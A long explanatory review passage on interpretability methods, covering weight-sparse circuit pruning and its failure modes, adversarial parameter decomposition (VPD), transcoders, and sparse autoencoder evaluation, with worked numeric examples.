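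| Question mark or full stop | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | Doesn't distinguish questions from statements at the end of the sentence |

The node in the top row distinguishes male from female names in both the circuit and the full model. Pruning might have removed an input that raises its activation on every name, which would change the description of the node but not the information it carries. The other two examples are more serious. In the full model, the node doesn't carry the relevant information at the point where the circuit uses it, so a label based on its behaviour in the circuit would be wrong for the full model.

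Drori also ranked nodes by how much the model's loss rose when each was ablated, and checked how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. Every circuit did poorly. Drori didn't treat this as strong evidence, because the missing nodes were active on most inputs and had no clear meaning. They may just keep activations within their normal range, as a constant would.

### Two rules that agree on the training prompts

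In the simplified IOI task, the pronoun should match the first of two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned using only prompts in which the two names had opposite genders. On these prompts, choosing the pronoun that matches the first name gives the same answer as choosing the one that doesn't match the second name. The two rules give different answers when the names have the same gender.

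| First name | Second name | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him |
| Rita | Alex | her | her |
| Leo | Alex | him | her |
| Rita | Mia | her | him |

The full model was right 89% of the time on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender prompts. If it had relied on the second name, it would have been wrong on nearly all the same-gender prompts, so it must mainly use the first name.

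Drori ran the pruning 100 times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. In 77 runs, the circuit reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, so they had implemented only the wrong rule. Others generalised much better, but the target loss did not distinguish the two kinds.

The wrong rule may be a real but minor part of the model. This could explain why the model does slightly worse on same-gender prompts, although Drori didn't test it. But a circuit that contains only this rule is a bad explanation of a model that usually follows the other rule. By contrast, the word-copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues differed between runs but were interchangeable. Differences between runs can therefore be harmless or can mean that the circuits follow different rules, and researchers need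 prompts outside the pruning data to tell which.

Testing same-gender prompts is easy once someone has thought of the two rules. For a more complex behaviour, researchers may not know which alternative rules fit the pruning data, or which prompts would distinguish between them as a result.

### How layer normalisation amplifies a weak signal

Transformers contain layer normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream so that later components receive numbers of a standard size. In simplified form, it divides a list of activations x by its overall magnitude:

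$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

Pruning removes most of what the model normally writes to the residual stream, so the stream's magnitude falls. Layer normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies whatever is left. Drori suggested that if many nodes in the full model each contribute a little to the right answer, a circuit can keep only a few of them, because the amplification compensates for the missing ones.

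In the invented example below, six nodes each add 1 to the signal for the right word. The rest of the activity has a magnitude of 8 and is unrelated to the choice, so the total magnitude is √(6² + 8²) = 10. The circuit keeps one of the six nodes and a little of the other activity. The final layer multiplies the normalised signal by 5 to get the logit difference between the right word and the wrong one.

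| | Signal | Other activity | Divided by | Normalised signal | Probability of the right word | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 6 | 8 | 10 | 0.6 | 95% | 0.05 |
| Circuit | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 98% | 0.02 |
| Circuit, full model's divisor | 1 | 0.75 | 10 | 0.1 | 62% | 0.47 |

The circuit contains only a sixth of the signal but has a lower loss than the full model. With the full model's divisor, the circuit misses a target of 0.15 by a wide margin. Rescaling could also restore the strength that the head loses by averaging over seven tokens.

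Drori measured the magnitude just before the final normalisation and confirmed that it was smaller in the pruned model. Drori then froze the normalisation by recording the divisors in the full model for each batch of prompts and reusing them when running the circuit. With the normalisation frozen, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss, as the explanation predicts.

Freezing the divisors had a mixed effect on generalisation. The resulting circuits did better on same-gender prompts in the model with a width of 3,072 channels but, to Drori's surprise, worse in the model with a width of 1,024. The difference could be due to luck, because Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and reused them in all 100 runs. Freezing the divisors prevents one way of getting a misleadingly small circuit, but these results give no reason to think that it is the only way.

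Gao and colleagues used a close relative of layer normalisation that also rescales activations by their size. After choosing a circuit, they fit a scale and a shift to its final logits, which can amplify its signal further. If the signal is weak but consistent, multiplying the logits makes the circuit's answers more confident and lowers its loss. They made this adjustment because circuits were often badly calibrated, and wrote that it was unclear whether the adjustment was principled.

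### Zero ablation and mean ablation

The original method set nodes outside the circuit to their average (mean ablation), but Drori set them to zero. This produced smaller circuits at the same loss in all but one comparison, and usually much smaller ones. Drori didn't establish why, but layer normalisation is a likely reason. Zeroing nodes shrinks the residual stream more than mean ablation does, so layer normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies the remaining signal more. Mean ablation can also leave constants that favour the wrong answer, and a circuit then needs extra nodes to counteract them.

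This reasoning doesn't hold for every model, since zero ablation also deletes constants that a circuit needs. A commenter on the post who had run similar experiments said they had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits than zero ablation.

Drori's use of zero ablation limits how far the four tests count against the results of Gao and colleagues, who used mean ablation. Drori switched to zero ablation early on because it improved the trade-off between circuit size and loss, but later concluded that mean ablation may have given more faithful circuits. With mean ablation, the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes instead of about ten. Drori's models were also smaller than most of those in the original work and were trained on stories instead of code. The tests therefore show that this kind of search can go wrong, but not that the 12-node quotation circuit is wrong.

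Zero ablation remains in use. *Sparse Transformer*, which limits how many neurons are active at once instead of how many weights are nonzero, used it on a circuit of 11 neurons. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the circuit gives "eat" at least 95% of the probability that the full model gives it. The paper also forced the activation of a neuron for hunger strongly negative in the full model, which made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs more likely. This is better evidence about that neuron than the 95% figure, because the rest of the network was still running.

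### Better searches and evidence for sparse training

Drori blamed the pruning method and said that the results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. Drori proposed finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, and checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. One commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to ablate. The version of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 kept the original abstract, which describes the circuits as validated "with considerable rigor".

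Zhang changed the search to address two of the problems. The new version matches circuits to the model's own decisions and requires every layer normalisation to divide by at least as much as it does in the full model. The circuits it found in a vision model agreed with the full model on about 90% of test images, compared with at most 68% for random circuits of the same size.

Zhang also tested whether the circuits contained what the model depends on. Removing 70% of the vision model's weights without retraining it badly damaged its recognition of some classes. Accuracy on American alligators, for example, fell from 92% to 48%. Zhang then restored only the removed weights that lay inside the alligator circuit, and accuracy returned to 92%. Across 100 classes, restoring the weights in each class's own circuit reversed 93% of the total drop in the log-probability of the correct class. Restoring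 the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes reversed at most 42%.

This is good evidence that a learned mask can locate nodes that matter, and it doesn't depend on the circuit's own loss. But these circuits are not small. When trimmed to a common level of fidelity, they contained on average 15% of the model's 74,160 nodes, or about 11,000. The test also doesn't show what the nodes do.

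A later experiment that involves no circuits supports the view that the sparse models themselves are interpretable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "the word is a verb of speech". To score each rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the lost performance came back. They also restored it only where the rule didn't apply, which should bring back very little if the rule is correct.

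A rule that applies everywhere would pass both checks perfectly but give no information about the weight, just as the whole model is a perfectly faithful but uninformative explanation of itself. Any rule that applied to more than half of the text was therefore rejected. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that had a passing rule. Pythia-70m is an ordinary dense language model.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on ten new samples of text |
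|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Choosing the best of 100 rules inflated the scores in the left-hand column. On new text, nearly all of the dense models' successes disappeared, while the sparse models kept a much larger share of theirs. Because the experiment removed only one weight at a time, the rest of the model kept working almost normally, so a search had little opportunity to create a new mechanism. The results therefore support the view that sparse training makes models easier to interpret. But they are modest, because 85% or more of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what it does.

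Scaling is a separate obstacle. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect the approach to reach the most capable models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, describes keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as an open challenge.

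Gao and colleagues therefore tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar edit to whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest that both models represent some of the same information, but not that they compute with it in the same way.

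## Parameter decomposition tested with adversarial ablation

Circuit searches such as Drori's usually switch off everything outside the circuit at once. This can miss parts of the network that matter, because two parts can push the output in opposite directions, and deleting both then changes nothing.

A stricter check uses an optimiser, called the adversary, to choose which discarded parts to switch off and which to leave on. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and their collaborators built this check into a method for breaking a model's weights into simple parts. They also used it to show how much a plain search can leave out.

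### Deletions that cancel out

Suppose a model's logit for "her" is 5 higher than its logit for "his". Component A contributes +3 to this difference, component B contributes −3, and the rest of the model contributes +5.

| Deleted | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 |
| A and B | 5 |
| A only | 2 |
| B only | 8 |

If a test only deletes both components together, the output doesn't change and both seem unimportant. But removing A alone would cut the logit difference by more than half. The explanation would also fail on any input where A is active and B isn't. The negative heads in GPT-2 small could play B's role.

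The loophole grows with the number of parts. Suppose a model has 21 parts, and ten contribute +3, ten contribute −3 and one contributes +1, for a total of 1. A circuit containing only the weakest part has perfect fidelity and a sparsity of 0.95, although each part it omits has three times the effect. Of the roughly one million ways to delete some of the 20 stronger parts, 184,756 leave the output unchanged, and a sparsity penalty favours deleting all 20.

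The search can also reach totals other than the model's real output, as high as 9 or as low as −9, by keeping three parts. A language model has thousands of parts with effects of many different sizes, so a search that may delete any combination of them can produce almost any result with very few nodes.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore require that removing any combination of the unimportant parts leave the output unchanged. By this rule, A and B are both important. In the 21-part model, an adversary that deletes the ten positive parts and keeps the negative ones lowers the output from 1 to −29, so the one-part circuit fails the test.

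### Splitting the weights into simple parts

Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), doesn't start from attention heads or neurons. It starts from the weight matrices, the tables of learned numbers that turn one list of activations into the next. VPD writes each matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each rank-one part measures how strongly the incoming activations match its "read" direction V. It then multiplies its "write" direction U by that number and adds the result to the output. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, for example, several parts respond mainly to the first character of an emoticon. A part can spread across several attention heads, and a matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns.

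A second network predicts a causal importance g for every part at every word position, from 0 (safe to remove) to 1 (needed). VPD then multiplies each part by a mask:

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

A part with g = 1 always runs at full strength. A part with g = 0.4 can run at any strength from 0.4 to 1, and a part with g = 0 can run anywhere from fully off to fully on. Training adjusts the parts and the importances together to keep the masked model's output close to the original's, as measured by KL divergence.

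The masks depend on how r is chosen. The earlier version of the method, SPD, drew r at random (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, 2025). It worked well on small artificial networks with known mechanisms. One of these networks compressed five inputs into two units. SPD had 20 parts available for its weight matrix but used only five, one for each input, and their directions matched the true ones almost perfectly.

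Random masks can miss the worst combinations. In the 21-part example, a random choice of strengths typically shifts the output by about 4, while the worst choice shifts it by 30. A shift of 4 would be enough to expose the one-part circuit, but not to show how badly it can fail. In a real model, the harmful combinations may be so rare that random masks almost never include them. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition of a language model using only random masks, an adversary could find masks that made the output worse than random guessing.

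VPD adds masks chosen by gradient ascent. The adversary calculates how a small change in each r would affect the KL divergence, moves every r in the direction that increases the divergence, and repeats. It can change each mask only within the range that the part's importance allows, so it cannot change the mask of a part with g = 1.

### What each term of the objective prevents

VPD minimises a weighted sum of five terms, and each of them blocks a way of scoring well with a bad decomposition.

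| Term | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Output matching under adversarial masks | Parts that matter could count as unimportant because their effects cancel |
| Output matching under random masks | Training could stall early, or improve the worst case at the expense of the average |
| Penalty on total importance | Every part could have g = 1, so that no mask ever removed anything |
| Penalty on frequently important parts | Unrelated mechanisms could share one part |
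| Penalty on leftover weights | The parts could add up to a different network from the original |

Suppose two unrelated mechanisms share a part, and each is needed at 25 of 100 word positions, never at the same ones. The total importance is 50 whether or not the part is split in two. But the frequency penalty grows as s log₂(1 + s), where s is the number of positions at which a part is important, so splitting the part lowers the penalty from 284 to 235.

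The method treats the difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts as one more part, whose g is always 0. The adversary can therefore remove or keep this difference, which makes it hard to hide useful computation there.

Treating the whole model as a single component is another trivial solution, because it would reproduce every output perfectly using only one component. VPD excludes this by limiting each component to rank one. Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider rank and frequency ideal measures of simplicity, and say that finding a principled measure is an open problem.

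The paper uses another degenerate solution to explain why the adversarial term is necessary. A decomposition could have a separate component for each training text, which reproduces the model's output on that text and counts as important nowhere else. One last component, never counted as important, makes up the difference from the original weights. This decomposition has perfect fidelity with only one important component per text, but it is a lookup table that can be built without looking inside the model. It fails once the masks can switch on components that belong to other texts, because these interfere with the output.

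The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs. If one set of parts explains the model's output on one text and a second set explains it on another, running both sets together should still give the right output on each.

### How well the decomposition holds up

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allotted 38,912 parts to the model's 24 weight matrices (excluding those that convert words to activations and back), and VPD used 9,972 of them. On average, 205 of the parts in use (2.1%) were important at any one word position.

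Running only the important parts raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached that loss after about 12% of its training, so running only these parts loses much of its ability.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that adding this loss to the training objective makes almost perfect reconstruction trivial without capturing more of the model's computation, so they keep it out of training to preserve its value as a measure. Many circuit searches, by contrast, directly optimise the output of the kept parts.

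The network that predicts the importances would make such cheating easy. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain, and it reads the whole text, including words after the current position. It could in principle convey the answer through its choice of parts, as the image selectors did through their choice of pixels. Random and adversarial masks make this much harder because they can leave unselected parts active too.

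To test the finished decomposition, the researchers gave the adversary more and more steps to find harmful masks.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 words and word fragments in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. Setting all the decomposed weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. The decomposition therefore withstands a weak adversary, but a strong one can find combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal ruins the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is less robust than they would like.

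### Six parts or 150

The clearest evidence about other circuit methods comes from single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the parts of the model responsible for this prediction and drew them as an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly each part influences the others on a given prompt.

They ran the search twice, each time learning new importances that kept the probability of "her" high with as few parts as possible. One search also had to keep it high under random and adversarial masks, and ended up with 150 parts. The other tested only the kept parts by themselves, as most circuit searches do, and ended up with six. The table shows the probability of "her" when they ran each graph in three ways.

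| What runs | 150-part graph | Six-part graph |
|---|---|---|
| Only the parts in the graph | 100% | 89.5% |
| The graph, with other parts at random strengths | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| The graph, with other parts at strengths chosen by the adversary | 44.3% | Below 0.05% |

The six-part graph passes the ordinary test and does even better with random masks. Only adversarial ablation shows that it is incomplete. The researchers also consider it a flaw that such small graphs often outperform the model. But the 150-part graph also gives "her" a higher probability than the model's 58.6%, because both searches rewarded a high probability instead of a match with the model.

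Four of the six parts carry the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. The six parts correspond almost exactly to the strongest parts of the two main pathways in the larger graph, and they also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". Removing one of them from the full model changed the model's top prediction to "his".

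A reader of the small graph would therefore learn something true about the model, but would be wrong to conclude that the remaining parts do nothing. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six parts are enough to promote "her" but don't suppress other pathways that would lead to different words. Even the 150-part graph is incomplete, since the adversary can still push the probability of "her" below the model's own.

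A second example gives stronger evidence because it includes a test on the full model. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 54.7%. The search kept 158 parts with the adversary and 14 without it. The researchers then took the larger graph's output parts for the second layer's attention and removed them at the last position.

| Where they removed the parts | Probability of the closing bracket afterwards |
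|---|---|
| Full model | 1.5% |
| 158-part graph, adversarial masks | 2.1% |
| 158-part graph, only the kept parts running | About 100% |

These parts are essential in the full model. The adversarial test shows this, while the ordinary test suggests that they make no difference. Testing the same graph therefore gives opposite results depending on what happens to the parts outside it.

Bushnaq and colleagues believe this problem is likely to affect any method that picks out a subnetwork by masking without an adversary, which includes much of the published work on circuits. The reasoning is good, but these tests don't show how wrong published circuits are. They involve a few prompts in one small model, and a search on a single prompt can more easily find a convenient cancellation than a search that must work on hundreds of prompts. Wang and colleagues had also used a kind of adversarial test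 when they searched for the most damaging knockouts, but they knocked out heads inside the circuit rather than outside it.

### How much robustness to demand

A strong adversary can also break a good explanation. Networks seem to pack more mechanisms into a layer than it has neurons, so mechanisms that an input doesn't need still add a little noise. This noise is normally small because the contributions are unrelated and mostly cancel.

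Suppose 10,000 inactive parts each shift the output by 0.01, up or down at random. Together they shift it by about 1. If an adversary deletes every part with a negative contribution, the remaining parts shift the output by about 50, which could overwhelm the real signal. The strict rule would then count all 10,000 parts as important, although the model isn't really using any of them.

Bushnaq and colleagues respond by making the adversary use the same r for a given part across all texts in a batch. In the example, the signs of the noise differ from one input to the next. A set of deletions that produces a shift of 50 on one input would typically produce a shift of about 0.7 on another, so the adversary gains little by tailoring its choice to one input. A systematic flaw, such as a lookup table, affects many inputs, so the adversary can still find it.

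In the test with up to 320 steps, the adversary had to find one set of masks that did damage across 128 texts, so noise in individual texts is a less likely explanation for the collapse. However, the adversary could still adjust nearly 39,000 values. Training uses a version that takes less compute, in which each position in the batch has its own masks, but these carry over from one batch to the next while the texts change.

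The objection applies more strongly to the attribution graphs. Each graph involves only one prompt, so the masks can't be shared across a batch. Instead, the researchers let the adversary control only the parts that the original decomposition had marked as important on that prompt, and set the rest at random. The adversary can still tune its masks to the prompt, so some of the 150 parts may be there only to stop it from exploiting small effects. The bracket experiment is less vulnerable because removing the parts from the full model had a similar effect.

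The test may also be too strict, because it lets the adversary delete parts of a single mechanism separately. If components A and B in the first example always worked together, it might be reasonable to treat them as one mechanism, and then only deleting both would matter. VPD groups its rank-one parts into larger components only after training, so during training the adversary can split a mechanism that researchers would later treat as a unit. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this makes much difference in practice.

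They admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, and suggest that it depends on the changes someone might really make to the model. For example, a developer might want to erase the model's knowledge of biology by removing parts that matter only in texts about biology. The model should then behave as before on other texts. A decomposition could still be good enough for this if it fails only under extremely rare combinations of deletions, but not if it has a systematic flaw.

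This standard seems sensible, but it makes the required robustness depend on the user's purpose. It is also hard to apply in advance, since nobody can list every edit people will want to make. A circuit passes an adversarial test only for a particular number of steps and restriction on the masks, so both need to be reported with the result.

### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders. They replaced all four MLPs with each method's reconstructions and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. The loss rose less with VPD for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting them.

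That comparison favoured VPD, because VPD trains on the model's final output while ordinary transcoders learn to reproduce each layer's activations. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer did better. With 16 active latents per layer, the best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

The transcoders' advantage depended on testing them the same way they were trained. In one set-up, each transcoder receives the original model's activations, and in the other it receives activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows the rise in loss, which was smallest when the training and testing set-ups matched.

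| | Tested on original activations | Tested with earlier errors included |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors included | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

A transcoder that accurately copied its layer would do about equally well in both tests. These transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors, which improved the final output without making any of them a better description of its layer. If the researchers had run only the matched test, they would have preferred the less accurate explanation. VPD was more stable because its parts are pieces of the original weights and were exposed to many kinds of ablation during training.

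VPD also avoided a problem similar to the lookup table, the splitting of one general unit into many narrow ones as a dictionary grows. When the researchers made the transcoders' dictionaries eight times larger, 57% of the latents in the small per-layer version had more than one close match in the large one. With the same increase in available parts, the figure for VPD was 2.7%.

VPD was less consistent across repeated runs than ordinary per-layer transcoders. The write and read directions of its parts had an average similarity of about 0.5 to their closest matches in other runs, where 1 means identical, while the transcoders scored 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a low score doesn't necessarily mean that any run is wrong, but it makes it harder to treat the parts from one run as the model's only true mechanisms.

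They also used the decomposition to edit the model by hand, changing the write direction of one emoticon part so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, which is evidence about the part that doesn't come from a reconstruction score. However, they picked an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

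## Sparse autoencoders and their random baselines

Transcoders are one of several methods that describe a network's activity with a dictionary of latents. The best known is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reproduce the activations at one point in a model using only a few latents at a time. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one concept the model uses, such as legal language or words that start with S.

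This hope rests on the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and each activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. A model can then represent far more concepts than it has neurons, as long as only a few are present at once. Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. On several of these scores, SAEs with random parts come close to fully trained ones.

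### Reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into latent activations z, and a decoder, which turns z into a reconstruction x̂:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of the decoder matrix is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Standard training minimises

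$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\right]$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The penalty, weighted by λ, is the sum of the latent activations, so it pushes as many of them as possible to zero.

Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only the k most active latents on each input, while BatchTopK applies the same limit to the average over a batch of inputs. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold it must exceed to fire. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the input by itself.

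Researchers usually report L0, the average number of active latents, together with the explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2}$$

Explained variance measures fidelity here. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation. Sparsity and fidelity both have trivial optima, as they do for circuits. An SAE whose latents never fire has an L0 of 0. An SAE can also reconstruct every activation perfectly without explaining anything, by using two latents for each number in the activation, one for positive values and one for negative values.

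### How sparsity rewards a wrong dictionary

When one concept implies another, the penalty can favour a wrong dictionary even if the right one reconstructs every activation perfectly. For example, every occurrence of the word "short" is a word that starts with S. Suppose that 25% of words start with S (property A) and 5% are the word "short" (property B), so 5% have both properties.

| Word | Share of words | Correct dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
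|---|---|---|---|
| "short" | 5% | A and B fire | Only B fires |
| Other words starting with S | 20% | A fires | A fires |
| All other words | 75% | Neither fires | Neither fires |
| Average L0 | | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Reconstruction error | | 0 | 0 |

In the absorbing dictionary, B's latent adds the directions for both properties at once, so A's latent doesn't need to fire on "short". L0 falls from 2 to 1 on that word, and the reconstruction stays perfect. But A's latent, which looks like a detector for words that start with S, now misses "short".

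Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and proved that the standard loss encourages it. If B's latent includes a fraction δ of A's direction, A's latent only has to fire at strength 1 − δ on "short", and the penalty on that word falls from 2 to 2 − δ. Every increase in δ therefore lowers the loss. Researchers often fix the length of the decoder directions. B's latent would then have to fire at a strength of about 1.41 to add both directions, but the penalty would still be below 2.

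They also trained small SAEs on four artificial features. The SAEs recovered all four when the features fired independently, but absorption appeared when one feature fired only alongside another.

The "short" example comes from a real SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. One of its latents fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a starts-with-S component about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating it affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other latent did. That effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the starts-with-S component from the latent's direction.

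Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in SAEs that were sparser or had more latents. The measure counts only cases in which the main latent doesn't activate and a single other latent clearly dominates, so it probably underestimates the problem. The latent for S is still meaningful, since it tracks most of the words it should. But absorption is dangerous for someone who uses a latent to watch for deception or bias, because the cases the latent misses look arbitrary and the SAE's scores don't reveal them.

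### What a wrong L0 does

Absorption requires one concept to imply another. If L0 is too low, an ordinary correlation is enough to corrupt the dictionary.

Suppose that A accompanies B 60% of the time and is rare otherwise, and that the SAE can activate only one latent per input. If B's latent adds only B's direction, the squared error is 1 whenever A is also present, so it averages 0.6 over inputs with B. If the latent adds B's direction plus 0.6 of A's, the error is 0.16 when A is present and 0.36 when it isn't, which averages 0.24. The mixed latent reconstructs better, although it adds some of A's direction on every input that contains B, whether or not A is present.

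Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, demonstrated this on artificial activations built from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. The SAE learned the true features exactly when L0 was set to 11, but when L0 was set to 5, every latent was a mixture of features. The SAE with L0 set to 5 still had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than a dictionary of the true features limited to the same L0 (4.88). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary isn't a local optimum, so training moves away from it.

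Researchers commonly compare new SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower curve. That standard would rank a method that mixed the right features above one that found them exactly.

An L0 that is too high also causes latents to mix features, although many latents stay correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest checking how similar the decoder directions are, since mixtures of the same features point in similar directions. In the artificial data, the similarity was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, so the check is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one.

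In the two language models tested, SAEs isolated labelled concepts best at an L0 of around 200, whereas many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. But a single L0 won't suit every purpose, because in the earlier work on absorption, the latents for first letters were cleanest at an L0 between 25 and 100.

### 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four SAE designs on a harder artificial problem. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct L0 of 20, so a poorly chosen L0 can't explain the results.

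When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the problem was solvable. The other three designs had learned a different way to reconstruct the data fairly well.

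Real concepts vary greatly in frequency, so Korznikov and colleagues also ran a version in which the most common features appeared on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. Although all four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71, TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

In this version, the low recovery rate is less serious than it sounds, because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity. An SAE that finds only those has captured much of what goes on in the data, and training it to minimize reconstruction error does little to make it learn the rest. This reasoning doesn't apply to the version with equal frequencies, where three designs reached 0.67 with hardly any correct latents.

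TopK's success may depend on simple data, since the artificial features in Korznikov and colleagues' test fired independently, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the success to TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which used a larger artificial test with correlated features, also found that better reconstruction does not always come with better latents.

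### SAEs with frozen random parts

For real language models, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three baselines that weren't free to learn everything:

- **Frozen decoder:** each latent's direction stays at its random starting value. The encoder still learns when to fire it.
- **Frozen encoder:** what each latent responds to stays random. Training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
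- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction may move, but its cosine similarity to its random start must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns freely.

If the usual scores measured whether an SAE had learned the model's features, a fully trained SAE should beat all three baselines by a wide margin.

Most of the experiments used the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, where an activation is a list of 2,304 numbers and each SAE had 73,728 latents. There were three scores besides explained variance.

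The automated interpretability score tests whether people could describe the latents in words. A language model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a latent and writes a short description, such as "math expressions". Another copy of the model reads the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, so random guessing gives 0.5.

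Sparse probing finds the single latent that best separates texts with a labelled property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it. The score is the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses only that latent. Random guessing scores 0.5.

Researchers use the RAVEL benchmark to test causal editing. For example, they replace some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and let the model continue. A good edit changes the model's output for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its output for the language as French. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

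The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues report automated interpretability scores of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for trained SAEs. Some soft-frozen latents corresponded to recognisable concepts, such as expressions of time that refer to deadlines.

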